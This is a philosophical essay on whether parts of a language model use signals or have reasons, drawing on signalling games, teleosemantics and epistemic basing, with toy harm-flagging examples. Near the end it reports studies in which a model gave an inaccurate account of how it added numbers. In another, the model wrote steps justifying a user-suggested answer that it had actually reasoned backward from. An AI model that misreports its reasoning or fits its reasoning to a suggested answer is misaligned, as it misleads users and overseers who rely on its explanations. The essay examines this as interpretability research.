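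Real disputes usually involve both kinds of disagreement. Two researchers may argue about whether a model represents harm because one is reporting a probe result and the other requires an effect on the output. They can settle that part by saying which level they mean. But they may also expect the model to behave differently when harmful requests stop using the usual vocabulary, which they can test. A company that reads that its model "represents harm" and relies on the model to catch the request about brakes is making a prediction about the network, and that prediction can be wrong whichever theory of content is correct.

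## Whether a component can be the user of a signal

A lookout on a ship sees rocks and shouts, the helmsman turns the wheel, and the rudder swings, so the ship avoids the rocks. The shout affects both the helmsman and the rudder, but most people would say that only the helmsman used the warning.

Saying that a model uses a signal is different from saying that one of its components uses it. Ablation and patching can establish the first claim without establishing the second, because a component might only pass an effect along, as a rudder does. Philosophers have mostly approached this difference through a simple model of communication.

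### The signalling game

David Lewis, whose theory of causation underlies ablation and patching, published the model in 1969 to explain how a convention can give a sign its meaning. Planer and Godfrey-Smith retell his example of Paul Revere in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sexton of a Boston church is to hang one lantern in the tower if the British come by land and two if they come by sea. The sexton can see the British but needs Revere to organise the defence, and Revere can see only the lanterns.

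The smallest version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The sender sees only the state, and the receiver sees only the signal. Both get a payoff of 1 if the receiver does the first act in the first state or the second act in the second, and otherwise both get 0. A sender's rule assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's rule assigns an act to each signal. There are four possible rules on each side, which makes 16 combinations:

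| How the rules combine | Combinations | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The right act follows in both states | 2 | 1 |
| The wrong act follows in both states | 2 | 0 |
| The same act follows in both states | 12 | 0.5 |

Lewis called the two best combinations signalling systems. The first signal stands for the first state in one of them and for the second state in the other. The signal's meaning comes entirely from how the two rules combine.

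Lewis assumed rational players who knew each other's interests. In 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection can produce signalling systems even among organisms with little or no psychology. Trial-and-error learning can also produce them. So it is at least possible to treat parts of a network as players. In the toy case, the earlier layers are the sender, *b* (a listed word) is the signal, the component is the receiver, and flagging the request is the act. If the goal is to flag harmful requests, the sender and receiver succeed 95% of the time.

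Skyrms also proposed a measure of how much a single signal says about a state:

*information = log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]*

Half of all requests are harmful. When *b* = 1, the probability of harm rises from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives log₂ 1.9, or 0.93 bits. The probability that the request is harmless falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which gives log₂ 0.1, or −3.32 bits. Skyrms treats the whole list of such numbers as the signal's content, so a signal can favour harm without guaranteeing it. Weighting the two numbers by their new probabilities gives

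*0.95 × 0.926 − 0.05 × 3.322 ≈ 0.71 bits*,

which is the mutual information from before.

The formula also measures how much information a signal carries about acts. The component flags half of all requests, but it flags every request with *b* = 1, so the signal carries log₂ 2, or 1 bit, of information about the flag. A rudder would do just as well on this measure, since we can predict its position from the position of the wheel. To distinguish users of a signal from mere links in a causal chain, a theory needs further conditions on the receiver.

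Consumer-based theories of representation appeal to functions. Artiga gives a standard version in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*. A state is a representation if it lies between a sender and a receiver, the sender has the function of producing it in a certain situation, and the receiver has the function of responding to it in a certain way. Meerkats, for example, give different alarm calls for mammals, snakes and birds. The snake call means there is a snake, because the response to it helped past meerkats by getting them away from snakes.

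### Cao's argument about neurons

In 2012 the philosopher Rosa Cao argued that a single neuron hardly counts as a receiver. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. A signal means something only if it has a suitable receiver.
2. A suitable receiver is competent, meaning that it can gain rewards from its environment by acting on the signals it gets.
3. A suitable receiver also has some flexibility in how it responds to a signal.
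4. A single neuron has very little of either.
5. So the signals a neuron receives mean little or nothing about the world outside the animal.

The second step carries over the payoffs from Lewis's game. If no act is better for the receiver than any other, it is hard to say what information the signal should have contained. The third step excludes cases like a row of dominoes, where we can explain everything that happens without mentioning signals.

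Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Artiga quotes Cao's remark that a neuron's world "consists entirely of more neurons and the supporting cells around them". A neuron can affect its neighbours, but most neurons are many steps away from any food or muscle. In passages quoted in Hutto and Myin's *Evolving Enactivism*, Cao says that a receiver this small could represent little more than "I'm active!" She compares the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows a rulebook to answer notes in Chinese without understanding them. Larger groups of neurons do better, but on her account only the whole animal is both fully competent and fully flexible.

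Cao allows that neurons carry information. A neuron's activity may correlate closely with some small piece of the outside world, as *b* does with harm. But she denies that the activity means anything for the cell that receives it.

Hutto and Myin agree with Cao that single neurons don't receive meaningful signals, and they extend this conclusion to every part of the brain. They think correlation alone is enough to explain how brains guide behaviour. If they are right, no component of a network could receive a meaningful signal either. But Cao's premises don't support the broader conclusion, because larger groups of neurons come closer to meeting her conditions. Hutto and Myin base it on separate objections to theories of content.

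### Her conditions in an AI system

Cao wrote about brains, but her two conditions also make sense for the parts of an AI system. Two of the parts discussed below are reward models and value heads. A reward model is a separate network that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train a language model. The reward model is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A value head is a small extra output layer that predicts how much reward the language model will still receive.

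| Part | What its output affects | Flexible response? | Gains rewards by acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | The residual stream | A little | No |
| Reward model | Another model's training | Yes | No |
| Value head | The same model's training | A little | Only if accuracy is a reward |
| Whole language model | Text, and the world if it has tools | Yes | In training; disputed afterwards |

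An attention head is more flexible than the toy component, which does only one thing with *b*. In GPT-2 small, the Name Movers receive a signal about which name to avoid, and the name they copy depends on the other names in the sentence. But a head can act only on the residual stream, and in an ordinary run it gets nothing when the model gives the right answer.

The reward model is an unusual case because it scores another model's answers but receives no reward itself. It may respond to the same phrase differently in different answers, and its scores can greatly change how the other model behaves. But its own weights usually stay fixed while the other model is trained, so it is not affected by whether the answers improve.

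Outcomes do affect the value head. The training procedure compares the head's prediction with the actual reward and adjusts the head's weights to shrink the gap. But the head only predicts the reward and doesn't choose the words that lead to it. Someone could reply that accuracy is the value head's own reward. In that case the head would be competent, but only at a task about as narrow as the neuron's.

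A whole language model has the best claim to being the user of a signal. With tools, it can run code, check the result and try something else, and reinforcement learning changes its weights according to how well its actions worked. It is less clear what the model gains after training. A model that fixes a bug gets nothing during that run comparable to the food a frog gets by catching a fly, although developers may be more likely to keep using the model.

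### Whether the conditions are too strict

Artiga thinks Cao's conditions are too demanding. They follow from a version of the theory in which everything depends on the receiver and the receiver has to be an agent. His version requires only that the sender and receiver have suitable functions. When a frog snaps at a fly, its perceptual system is the sender and its motor system is the receiver, and neither is an agent.

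Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, applies the same idea to machines. Suppose an encoder sends the results of coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. When the decoder gets 101, it prints heads, tails, heads. The decoder gains nothing from this and can't do otherwise, but an engineer designed it and the encoder to work together to reproduce the tosses. For Mann, that makes the decoder a receiver and 101 a representation of the three tosses. By the same reasoning, the switch in a thermostat is a receiver of the bend in the metal strip.

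This seems to better explain why a faulty decoder is making mistakes. Still, Cao is right that a design gives the decoder a function but doesn't make the decoder better or worse off depending on the result.

Critics object that if so many things count as receivers, nearly everything in a brain or a network will count as a signal. Martínez and Artiga, in *Neural Oscillations as Representations*, reply with a case that their theory excludes. According to one hypothesis about attention, two groups of neurons pass activity between them more effectively when they fire in step. Something produces this synchrony, but probably no other part of the brain responds to it to get information about the world. The synchrony helps set up a channel but isn't itself a signal. The factor that rescales a language model's final vector plausibly belongs in the same category, because it changes the strength of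 everything that passes through, but no later component has the function of responding to it.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin would instead restrict what can count as a receiver. He allows that a very simple sensor can produce a representation, provided that the system that uses it can act independently. This excludes the decoder, and presumably the toy component. An attention head qualifies if independence only requires that its response depend on more than the one signal, but not if it requires the ability to start acting unprompted.

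Planer and Godfrey-Smith treat being the user of a signal as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, two agents with their own aims use a passive sign that sits between them and takes little effort to produce, such as a lantern. Inside the body, hormones come fairly close to this. Neurons fit less well because they also combine and transform what they receive, which makes the message hard to separate from its reader. Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn against counting everything downstream as the reader, and note that people tend to see senders and receivers where the fit is only partial.

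Attention heads arguably fit the model better than neurons do, because the residual stream is passive, like the lantern, and separate from the heads that read it. But the heads lack discretion. On Lewis's account, a sign describes a situation if the receiver has more discretion about how to respond, and gives a command if the sender has more discretion about when to send it. Neither side has any discretion in the toy case, so this test doesn't settle whether *b* is a description or a command.

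### Whether training gives a part its own function

Most replies to Cao rely on functions, so they apply to a trained component only if training gives that component a function. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection, but this leaves open whether individual parts have functions. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every weight in a network to reduce a single loss, which might suggest that only the whole network has a function.

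But natural selection also acts largely on whole animals. The pancreas's function is to make insulin because insulin helped animals with a pancreas survive. One overall score can therefore give different parts different functions.

Gradient descent also gives each part much more specific feedback than survival does. For a component that computes *y = w·h*, each training step makes the change

*change in w = −η · (slope of the loss with respect to y) · h*,

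where *η* is a small step size. The slope measures how much a slightly different output from this component would have changed the loss.

Suppose the component starts with the weights *v*, so it flags listed words, and the loss is *(y − t)²*, where *t* is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. On the request about the colleague's brakes, *h = u*, *y* = 0 and *t* = 1. The slope is 2(0 − 1) = −2, so the step adds 2*ηu* to the weights. On the question about the poisoned dog, *h = v*, *y* = 1 and *t* = 0, so the step subtracts 2*ηv*. The other two kinds of request change nothing at first, because the component already gets them right. After enough steps the weights are close to *u* because responding to harm lowered the loss, which is the same kind of explanation as the one for the pancreas.

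In a larger network, the slope also depends on what all the later components do with *y*, so a component can have a function of its own that it would not have without the others. For example, the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small usually lower the correct name's score. Perhaps this helped in training by keeping the other heads from being overconfident, but nobody could work that out from the Negative Name Movers alone.

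Some of what a component does may have no function. It may be left over from the network's initial random weights, or be a side effect of something useful. So to show that a head's function is to respond to a signal, researchers would need more than evidence that it responds now. They would also have to check saved copies of the network from earlier in training to see whether this response lowered the loss while the head was forming.

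Planer and Godfrey-Smith consider it central to signalling that the sender's rule and the receiver's rule help to explain each other, and gradient descent reproduces this feature. Training adjusts the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers at the same time, so each can adapt to the other. A probe, by contrast, is fitted to activations that never adapted to it, so even a successful probe is more like an eavesdropper than like the receiver in a signalling system.

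None of this gives a component rewards that it can act to obtain. A trained head can count as a receiver on Artiga's account and fail Cao's test, even if Artiga and Cao agree about everything that happened in training.

### Words for whole agents

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a more general objection in their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*. They argue that words such as "believes", "decides" and "interprets" apply to whole animals and not to their brains, let alone to single neurons. We learn to apply these words by watching how whole creatures behave, and a neuron does nothing that would count as hesitating or changing its mind. Saying that a neuron decides is therefore a confusion rather than a false hypothesis. They call this the mereological fallacy, the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole.

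Bennett and Hacker's objection is more fundamental than Cao's. They hold that nothing would count as a neuron interpreting a signal, so no experiment could show that one does. Experiments could in principle show that a part meets Cao's conditions.

Daniel Dennett replied that parts can have simpler versions of the states that whole people have, and that scientists explain real things by describing parts this way. He and William Lycan had both defended a method that relies on this. The method divides a mind into subsystems that each do something less clever than the whole, then divides those again until the parts are simple enough that a machine could obviously do their jobs. The explanation isn't circular as long as the parts become less capable at every stage.

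The indirect-object circuit is a good example of the method. At the top level, the model works out who receives the drink. One level down, some heads mark the repeated name as one to avoid, and others look for a remaining name and copy it. Below that, there is only multiplication and addition, which can be described without psychological words. Dennett and Lycan seem right that using words like "look for" at the higher levels did no harm.

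Bennett and Hacker are still right that words like "uses" encourage a mistake. We can define "the head uses the signal" to mean that the head's output depends on the signal and that training gave the head the function of responding this way. Many heads may then use signals, but it doesn't follow that a head could notice that a signal was unreliable and stop responding to it, as a helmsman might with a lookout who keeps raising false alarms.

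### Signals that many parts can read

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) reports signals inside Anthropic's Claude models that appear to be available to many later computations at once. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can draw on. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

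The team looked for signals that make a model more disposed to say a particular word. They ran a model on 1,000 texts and calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer's vector, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results into one matrix per layer:

*J = average of (change in the final vector / change in the vector at this layer)*

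Combining *J* with the matrix that produces the logits gives a direction for every word in the vocabulary. Because of the averaging, these directions reflect the model's general readiness to say a word rather than the word's role in one text.

The researchers then tested whether different computations would respond to the same signal. They gave the model unfinished sentences about France's capital, language and continent, and replaced the signal for "France" with the one for "China". The model completed all of them correctly for China. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Most failures occurred where the original signal was weak, especially with numbers.

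The weights supported the same conclusion, since perceptron layers in the middle of the model amplified these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The team also found a small group of attention heads that copy the signals from one token to another. When they planted a concept in the user's message and asked the model what it detected, it named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they removed those heads. Removing the heads changed the most likely next word in ordinary text only 5% of the time.

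In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who work on the brain version of the theory, see "several points of close similarity" with the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues point out that some of the theory's main elements are missing. They found no clearly separate processors, and the signals spread through the layers in a single pass, whereas activity in the brain loops back.

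The France experiment is good evidence that the model as a whole is flexible, since one signal can lead to a capital, a language or a continent depending on the question. But each later component could still have a completely fixed response, with the question determining which of them affect the answer. The team swapped the signal at every token across a band of layers and measured the model's final answer, so the result doesn't identify the components that responded. The amplification figures show that the perceptron layers are sensitive to these directions, but not what the layers do with them. To find a user in Artiga's sense, someone would have to trace the signal to a particular component, as path patching did for the Name Movers, and then show that training shaped that component's response to the signal.

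Another experiment shows that a claim of use can hold for one task and not for another. The team gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced the signal for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The signal was about equally easy to detect in all three tasks.

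They made this swap only at the tokens of the question, so the continuation may have relied on the same signal in the passage. A second experiment, on the length of a line of text, avoided this problem by changing the signal at every token. The model's stated line length went from 46 to 65 characters, but when it continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as before. The components that determine where a line breaks must get the length from some other signal.

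## Whether a signal can be a ground or reason for a component's output

A helmsman who turns the wheel because the lookout shouted has a reason for turning it. The rudder also moves because of the shout, but it has no reason for moving. Philosophers who study knowledge have worked out this distinction mainly for beliefs, and they call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the epistemic basing relation.

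People can have a reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason. In an example from Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring*, So-Hyun sees a hairless dog and recalls that dogs like that are usually Chinese Cresteds, just as her friend Adede tells her that it is one. So-Hyun has two reasons to believe it, but she might believe it only because Adede said so. If Adede was guessing, So-Hyun's belief is then based on a bad reason even though she has a good one. Most philosophers think a belief is justified only if it is based on a good reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*.

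The toy component looks similar. Its input contains *a*, which perfectly indicates whether the request is harmful, but its output depends only on *b*, the presence of a listed word.

### Reasons why and reasons for which

Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons II* (2016) distinguishes explanatory reasons from operative ones. For example, Jessie has a brain lesion that makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is an explanatory reason because it explains why she has the beliefs, but it isn't her reason for holding them. Bobby believes he will meet an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie. That is a terrible reason, but it is his reason, so it is operative. Ablation and patching find explanatory reasons for a component's output, but they don't settle whether any of those reasons is also operative.

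Philosophers also disagree about whether an operative reason is a mental state, such as Bobby's belief about the cookie, or a fact or proposition, such as that the cookie promised a reunion. On the first view, the signal *b* could itself be a reason for the flag. On the second, the reason would have to be whatever *b* represents, so a signal that represents nothing couldn't supply one. The dispute about what *b* represents therefore matters here too. If *b* represents that the request contains a listed word, that is some reason to think the request is harmful. But if *b* represents that the request is harmful, the supposed reason for concluding that it is harmful is just that it is harmful.

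### Four accounts of basing

On causal accounts, a belief is based on whatever causes it in the right way. In most versions, the cause that matters is the one sustaining the belief now, because people can lose their old reasons for a belief and gain new ones. Forgotten reasons are a difficulty for these versions. Most people don't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but they still seem justified in believing it.

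The best-known difficulty is that a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. Alvin Plantinga imagines suddenly seeing Sylvia, getting rattled, and spilling hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

Kevin McCain tries to solve the problem with the interventionist account of causation, which also underlies ablation and patching. Roughly, he says that a belief is based on a set of reasons if it meets these conditions:

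1. Each reason is a direct cause of the belief, so changing the reason can change the belief while the other causes stay fixed.
2. Each reason is an actual cause of the belief.
3. The reasons together would be enough for the belief without its other direct causes.

Seeing Sylvia isn't a direct cause, because the pain comes in between. But requiring a direct cause also excludes ordinary chains of reasoning. If Sally infers *q* from *p* and then *t* from *q*, her belief in *t* depends on *p* but wouldn't count as based on it. A direct cause may not be enough either. *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

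On counterfactual accounts, a belief can also be based on a reason that didn't cause it but would have in other circumstances. These accounts respond to Keith Lehrer's story about a superstitious lawyer. His client has committed seven murders, and everyone assumes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer reads in his cards that the client is innocent of the eighth, and believes it. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The case is so gruesome that the argument alone could never have convinced him, so only his faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thinks that the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge. Marshall Swain agrees, on the grounds that the argument would have caused the belief if the cards had not.

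Alvin Goldman and Sylvan both find the story unconvincing, and they seem right. If the argument makes no difference to what the lawyer believes, it is hard to see how it gives him knowledge. Swain's account also has trouble with the direction of reasoning. Suppose a student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. She could have calculated the length from the period instead, so Swain's account seems to imply that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period, when it is actually based on her measurement.

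On dispositional accounts, basing depends on how the person tends to think. John Turri says that a belief is based on a reason if the reason's causing the belief manifests a cognitive trait, such as a habit of trusting one's eyes. This excludes a case in which a random neural fault makes a man's belief that the lettuce has wilted sustain his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. But Sylvan points out that a person could have a settled habit of moving from one thought to another while believing that the two are unconnected. *Epistemic Reasons and the Basing Relation* (2001) develops a noncausal version for background beliefs, which it treats as contents of one large state. It explains basing by how these contents depend on each other in hypothetical cases.

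On doxastic accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the person believes that the reason supports it. Joseph Tolliver's version adds a condition to handle the pendulum case. The case of Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him, is a problem for these accounts. When the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel accepts this, but his belief that it is Tuesday doesn't thereby become based on his belief in God. Young children raise the opposite problem, because they seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence.

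We can apply these accounts to the toy component if we pretend that a flag is a belief that the request is harmful. The table also includes the earlier network with a backup. The request in that case mentions both poison and a gun, and the signal for the gun has no effect because the signal for poison is active.

| Account | Is the flag based on the listed word (*b*)? | Is it based on harm (*a*)? | In the backup network, is it based on the gun? |
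|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (McCain) | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactual (Swain) | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Dispositional (Turri) | Yes, if fixed weights count as a cognitive trait | No | No |
| Doxastic (Tolliver) | No | No | No |

Swain's account counts the gun as a ground because it would have caused the flag if the request hadn't mentioned poison. His verdict on harm is unclear because we have to imagine the component still flagging the request when *b* is 0. The component can't do that unless someone changes its weights, and the verdict depends on how they are changed. Tolliver's account gives "no" in every case because the network has no beliefs about what supports what.

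McCain's verdicts match what we would learn about reliance from an intervention. If a causal account of this kind is correct, and if outputs can be based on anything at all, then the second and fourth readings of "based on" differ only when a signal causes the output in the wrong way.

### A deviant cause inside a network

Transformers rescale the activation vector before a component reads it, which makes it easy to build a deviant case. Let the input be

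*h = k + a·u + b·v*,

where *k* is a vector of length one that is the same on every request, at right angles to *u* and *v*. The component reads only the direction *u*, after the network has divided *h* by its length:

*s = (u·h) / |h|*

It flags the request if *s* is above 0.65.

| *a* (harmful) | *b* (listed word) | Length of *h* | *s* | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | No |
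| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.58 | No |

The component flags the question about a colleague's brakes but not the one about poisoning a neighbour's dog. Changing *b* from 0 to 1 on a harmful request removes the flag, so the output relies on *b*. But *b* has this effect only because it makes the vector longer, which shrinks everything else. A signal of the same length in a new direction, encoding that the request is in French, would also remove the flag. If a researcher holds the length fixed at 1.41, changing *b* has no effect.

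This case is like the spilled tea. The listed word is a reason why the component didn't flag the request, but it would be strange to call it the component's reason for treating the request as harmless, since the word is, if anything, evidence of harm.

Not all accounts of basing exclude this case. McCain's excludes *b* if we list the length as a separate cause between *b* and the output. If we list only *a* and *b*, *b* is a direct cause. Turri's account readily excludes a random fault, but rescaling is a permanent part of the network and affects every input in the same way. To exclude this case, Turri would have to explain why rescaling isn't a cognitive trait. Doxastic accounts exclude the case, but they also exclude the original toy component.

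Researchers can detect this kind of deviance by freezing the scale, or by adding an unrelated signal of the same size. If the effect of *b* disappears when they freeze the scale, or if the unrelated signal has the same effect, the output isn't responding to *b* in particular. The original component, *y = v·h*, passes both tests. But a signal can pass them without being a reason. The depressive responds specifically to thoughts of fun, but his thought about suffering still isn't a conclusion he has drawn.

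### Whether only subjects have grounds

There is a simple argument that nothing inside a network could be a ground for a component's output, however the signal causes it:

1. A ground is a reason for which someone holds a belief.
2. Beliefs belong to subjects, such as people.
3. A component isn't a subject.
4. So a component's output has no grounds.

The first premise is too narrow. Smithies points out in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that people also act and feel for reasons. Someone can choose chocolate ice cream because she likes it, or feel sad because she has lost a toy.

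Perceptual experiences may have reasons too. Jenkin argues for this in *Crossmodal Basing* using an illusion. Listeners who watch a musician strike a marimba hear a longer tone when the gesture is long than when it is short, although both tones last equally long. Jenkin proposes that the listener sees a long gesture, hears a tone begin, and represents the gesture as causing the tone, and that the perceptual system stores the principle that longer gestures usually make longer tones. Together these support the conclusion that the tone is long, as the premises of an argument would.

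Jenkin doesn't define basing. She offers four signs of it, which she compares to the symptoms of an illness:

| Sign of basing | The marimba illusion | The toy component |
|---|---|---|
| The process represents causes and effects | Yes | No |
| Many parts of the mind or system can use the states that supply the reason | Mostly | Only if other components read *v* |
| The content of the reason supports the content of the result | Yes | Yes, if *b* stands for listed words and the flag for harm |
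| The transition is sensitive to how good the support is | Yes | Not during a run |

The evidence for the last sign is that the illusion weakens when the gesture and the tone are slightly out of time. It disappears when the sound is a clarinet's, because striking something doesn't produce a sustained note. The toy component lacks this sensitivity. It counts "poison" just as much in a question about saving a dog as in one about killing it. At most, training may have made the weights sensitive to support, if the component came to respond to the listed words because they usually accompanied harm.

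Susanna Siegel also argues that experiences can be rational or irrational. In one example, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her, and this makes his neutral face look angry to her. If the experience could not be irrational, it could give her a good reason to believe what she had already assumed. Siegel thinks this would make it far too easy to justify a belief, so she concludes that the experience is irrational because the belief that shaped it is.

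These arguments weaken the first premise more than the second. The marimba illusion is still the listener's experience, and Jenkin says basing is important because it reflects well or badly on the individual. She leaves open whether basing can occur entirely within a subsystem, but on her view a state that only one subsystem can use, such as an early visual signal about texture, doesn't normally supply a reason.

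Sylvan offers another way to accept the second premise while giving parts a role. When a person sees that something is square, a process in her leads from its look to her belief. She doesn't carry out that process herself, but it can still result in her believing it for a reason. Similarly, if models have reasons, a component could help make something a model's reason without having a reason itself.

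The third premise has the best support, although one popular argument for it rules out too much. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) holds that people are responsible for how well they make inferences. He excludes machines because we would at most blame their designers, builders or users, and he excludes the visual system because we don't blame people for what it does. Smithies replies that we don't hold dogs or toddlers responsible for their beliefs either. Yet a toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" has inferred who is there.

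Smithies seems right about toddlers, but his reply doesn't help components. The toddler's belief that her father is home can also make her run to the door or drop her toy, and she will give up that belief if her aunt walks in. The toy component has only its output. Even an attention head, which responds more flexibly, has nothing that plays so many roles. According to the whole-agent objection, even looking for beliefs in a head is a confusion. Whether or not that is right, there is no evidence that heads have beliefs, so the argument's conclusion still holds for components. It leaves open whether a whole model could have grounds.

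### Whether a reasoner must see the support

Boghossian adds a requirement, the taking condition, that would be hard even for a whole model to meet. Someone who recalls that it rained and concludes that the streets are wet is making an inference, he says, only if she takes the rain to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. This condition explains why the depressive isn't inferring anything. It also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person can't see that without the proof.

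The condition threatens an infinite regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. We can build the regress into the toy component. Let *t* be a signal that is 1 when listed words are a good guide to harm, and let the component compute

*y = t·b*.

The component now receives both a premise and a signal that the premise supports the conclusion. But no signal represents that *t* and *b* together support a flag. We could add another signal, *r*, for that and compute *y = r·t·b*, but then we would need a signal that all three together support a flag. However many signals we add, the component still has to multiply them without a signal representing that it should.

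Boghossian worries about two versions of this regress. If taking is a belief, it needs a justification, and getting one may require another inference. He answers that basic takings come from intuition, which needs no justification. The second version arises because a thinker has to apply the taking to the case at hand, which also looks like an inference. He gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, and does so without stopping to reason. Smithies replies that the player also has to believe the ball is coming to his left. Moving from the general intention and this belief to the stroke has the form of an inference, even if the player isn't conscious of it.

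Wright (2012) would drop the taking condition. He points out that people also draw inferences from suppositions, and from claims they think are false, to see what follows. Boghossian says that in quick, everyday cases the taking is tacit. Other philosophers treat a rule built into the mind's architecture as an implicit taking. A network's weights might count as taking in this very weak sense, but then so might the weights of a component that works like the depressive.

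The regress shows that some transitions have to happen without a further representation of support, but it doesn't show that representing support is useless. If someone discovers that the word list is out of date and *t* falls to 0, the component in *y = t·b* still receives *b* but no longer acts on it. The component then resembles the woman who stops trusting her thermometer when she learns it is broken.

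Hilary Kornblith finds a similar difference between animals. A frog keeps snapping at birdshot no matter how many times someone rolls it past. A piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal that has proved harmless. Kornblith counts the plover as reasoning because its response depends on what it has learned. Boghossian disagrees because a mere association between two thoughts can also depend on their contents.

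Researchers could tell a model in the prompt that some cue is unreliable, then measure whether the cue's signal has less effect on the answer. A weaker effect would be better evidence of reasoning than an unchanged one. But researchers might still learn nothing new about the component that reads the cue. In *y = t·b*, for example, earlier layers compute whether listed words are a good guide, and the component just multiplies two numbers.

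### A sum and its explanation

Unlike a component, a whole model can be asked for its reasons. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also traced the prompt about Dallas, compared the model's explanation of an answer with an attribution graph, the map of signals described earlier. The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

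The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, with units for numbers near 36 and near 60 feeding a unit for sums near 92. The other found the last digit, with a unit for numbers ending in 6 and 9 feeding a unit for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within 6 of 92. The researchers suggest that the model's explanation doesn't match how it adds because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a different process.

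The explanation was partly right, since both methods combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5, but the graph contradicts its claim about the carried 1. The graph is good evidence but not proof, because attribution graphs miss some of what a model computes. The earlier result for Llama 3.1 8B also supports the graph on this point, since the model's sums barely suffered when researchers removed its apparent carry signal.

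*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three other mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a line that winds around as it rises, and add by combining positions on it. On a circle of ten positions, for example, moving 6 steps from 0 and then another 9 ends at 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also uses circular representations of numbers. These results make it more plausible that models don't add the way children learn to at school. They don't replicate the mismatch, which would also require comparing each model's own account of how it adds with the method it uses.

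The mismatch shows that a stated ground can differ from the operative one, but not that the model has no operative grounds, since people misreport their reasons too. Jenkin's example is Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*, who convinces himself that he should leave Catherine because he no longer loves her. In fact, he still loves her and thinks he isn't good enough. The sum is also a problem for doxastic accounts. If the model can have beliefs at all, it may well believe that the carried 1 supports the answer 95. A purely doxastic account would then count the carrying as a ground for the answer, even if no carrying took place.

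In another example from the same study, the stated reasoning ran in the wrong direction, as in the pendulum problem. The researchers asked for a calculation that the model couldn't do, involving the cosine of a large number, and suggested an answer. The model wrote out steps and presented them as grounds for that answer, but the graph indicated that it had used the suggested answer to choose the steps.

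The addition graph also gives a better candidate for a ground than the toy signal *b*. The unit for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in other settings, including when the model had to predict the year of publication in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced this unit with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So the signal shows two of Jenkin's signs, since several computations can use it and its content supports the results it leads to.

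Even so, the signal isn't the unit's reason for its output. The unit doesn't believe that the sum is 95, and it couldn't cite the digits 6 and 9 to defend that answer or withdraw the answer if the digits turned out to be different. At most, the signal is a ground for the model's answer. That depends on whether the model believes the answer, which tracing the circuit in more detail wouldn't show.
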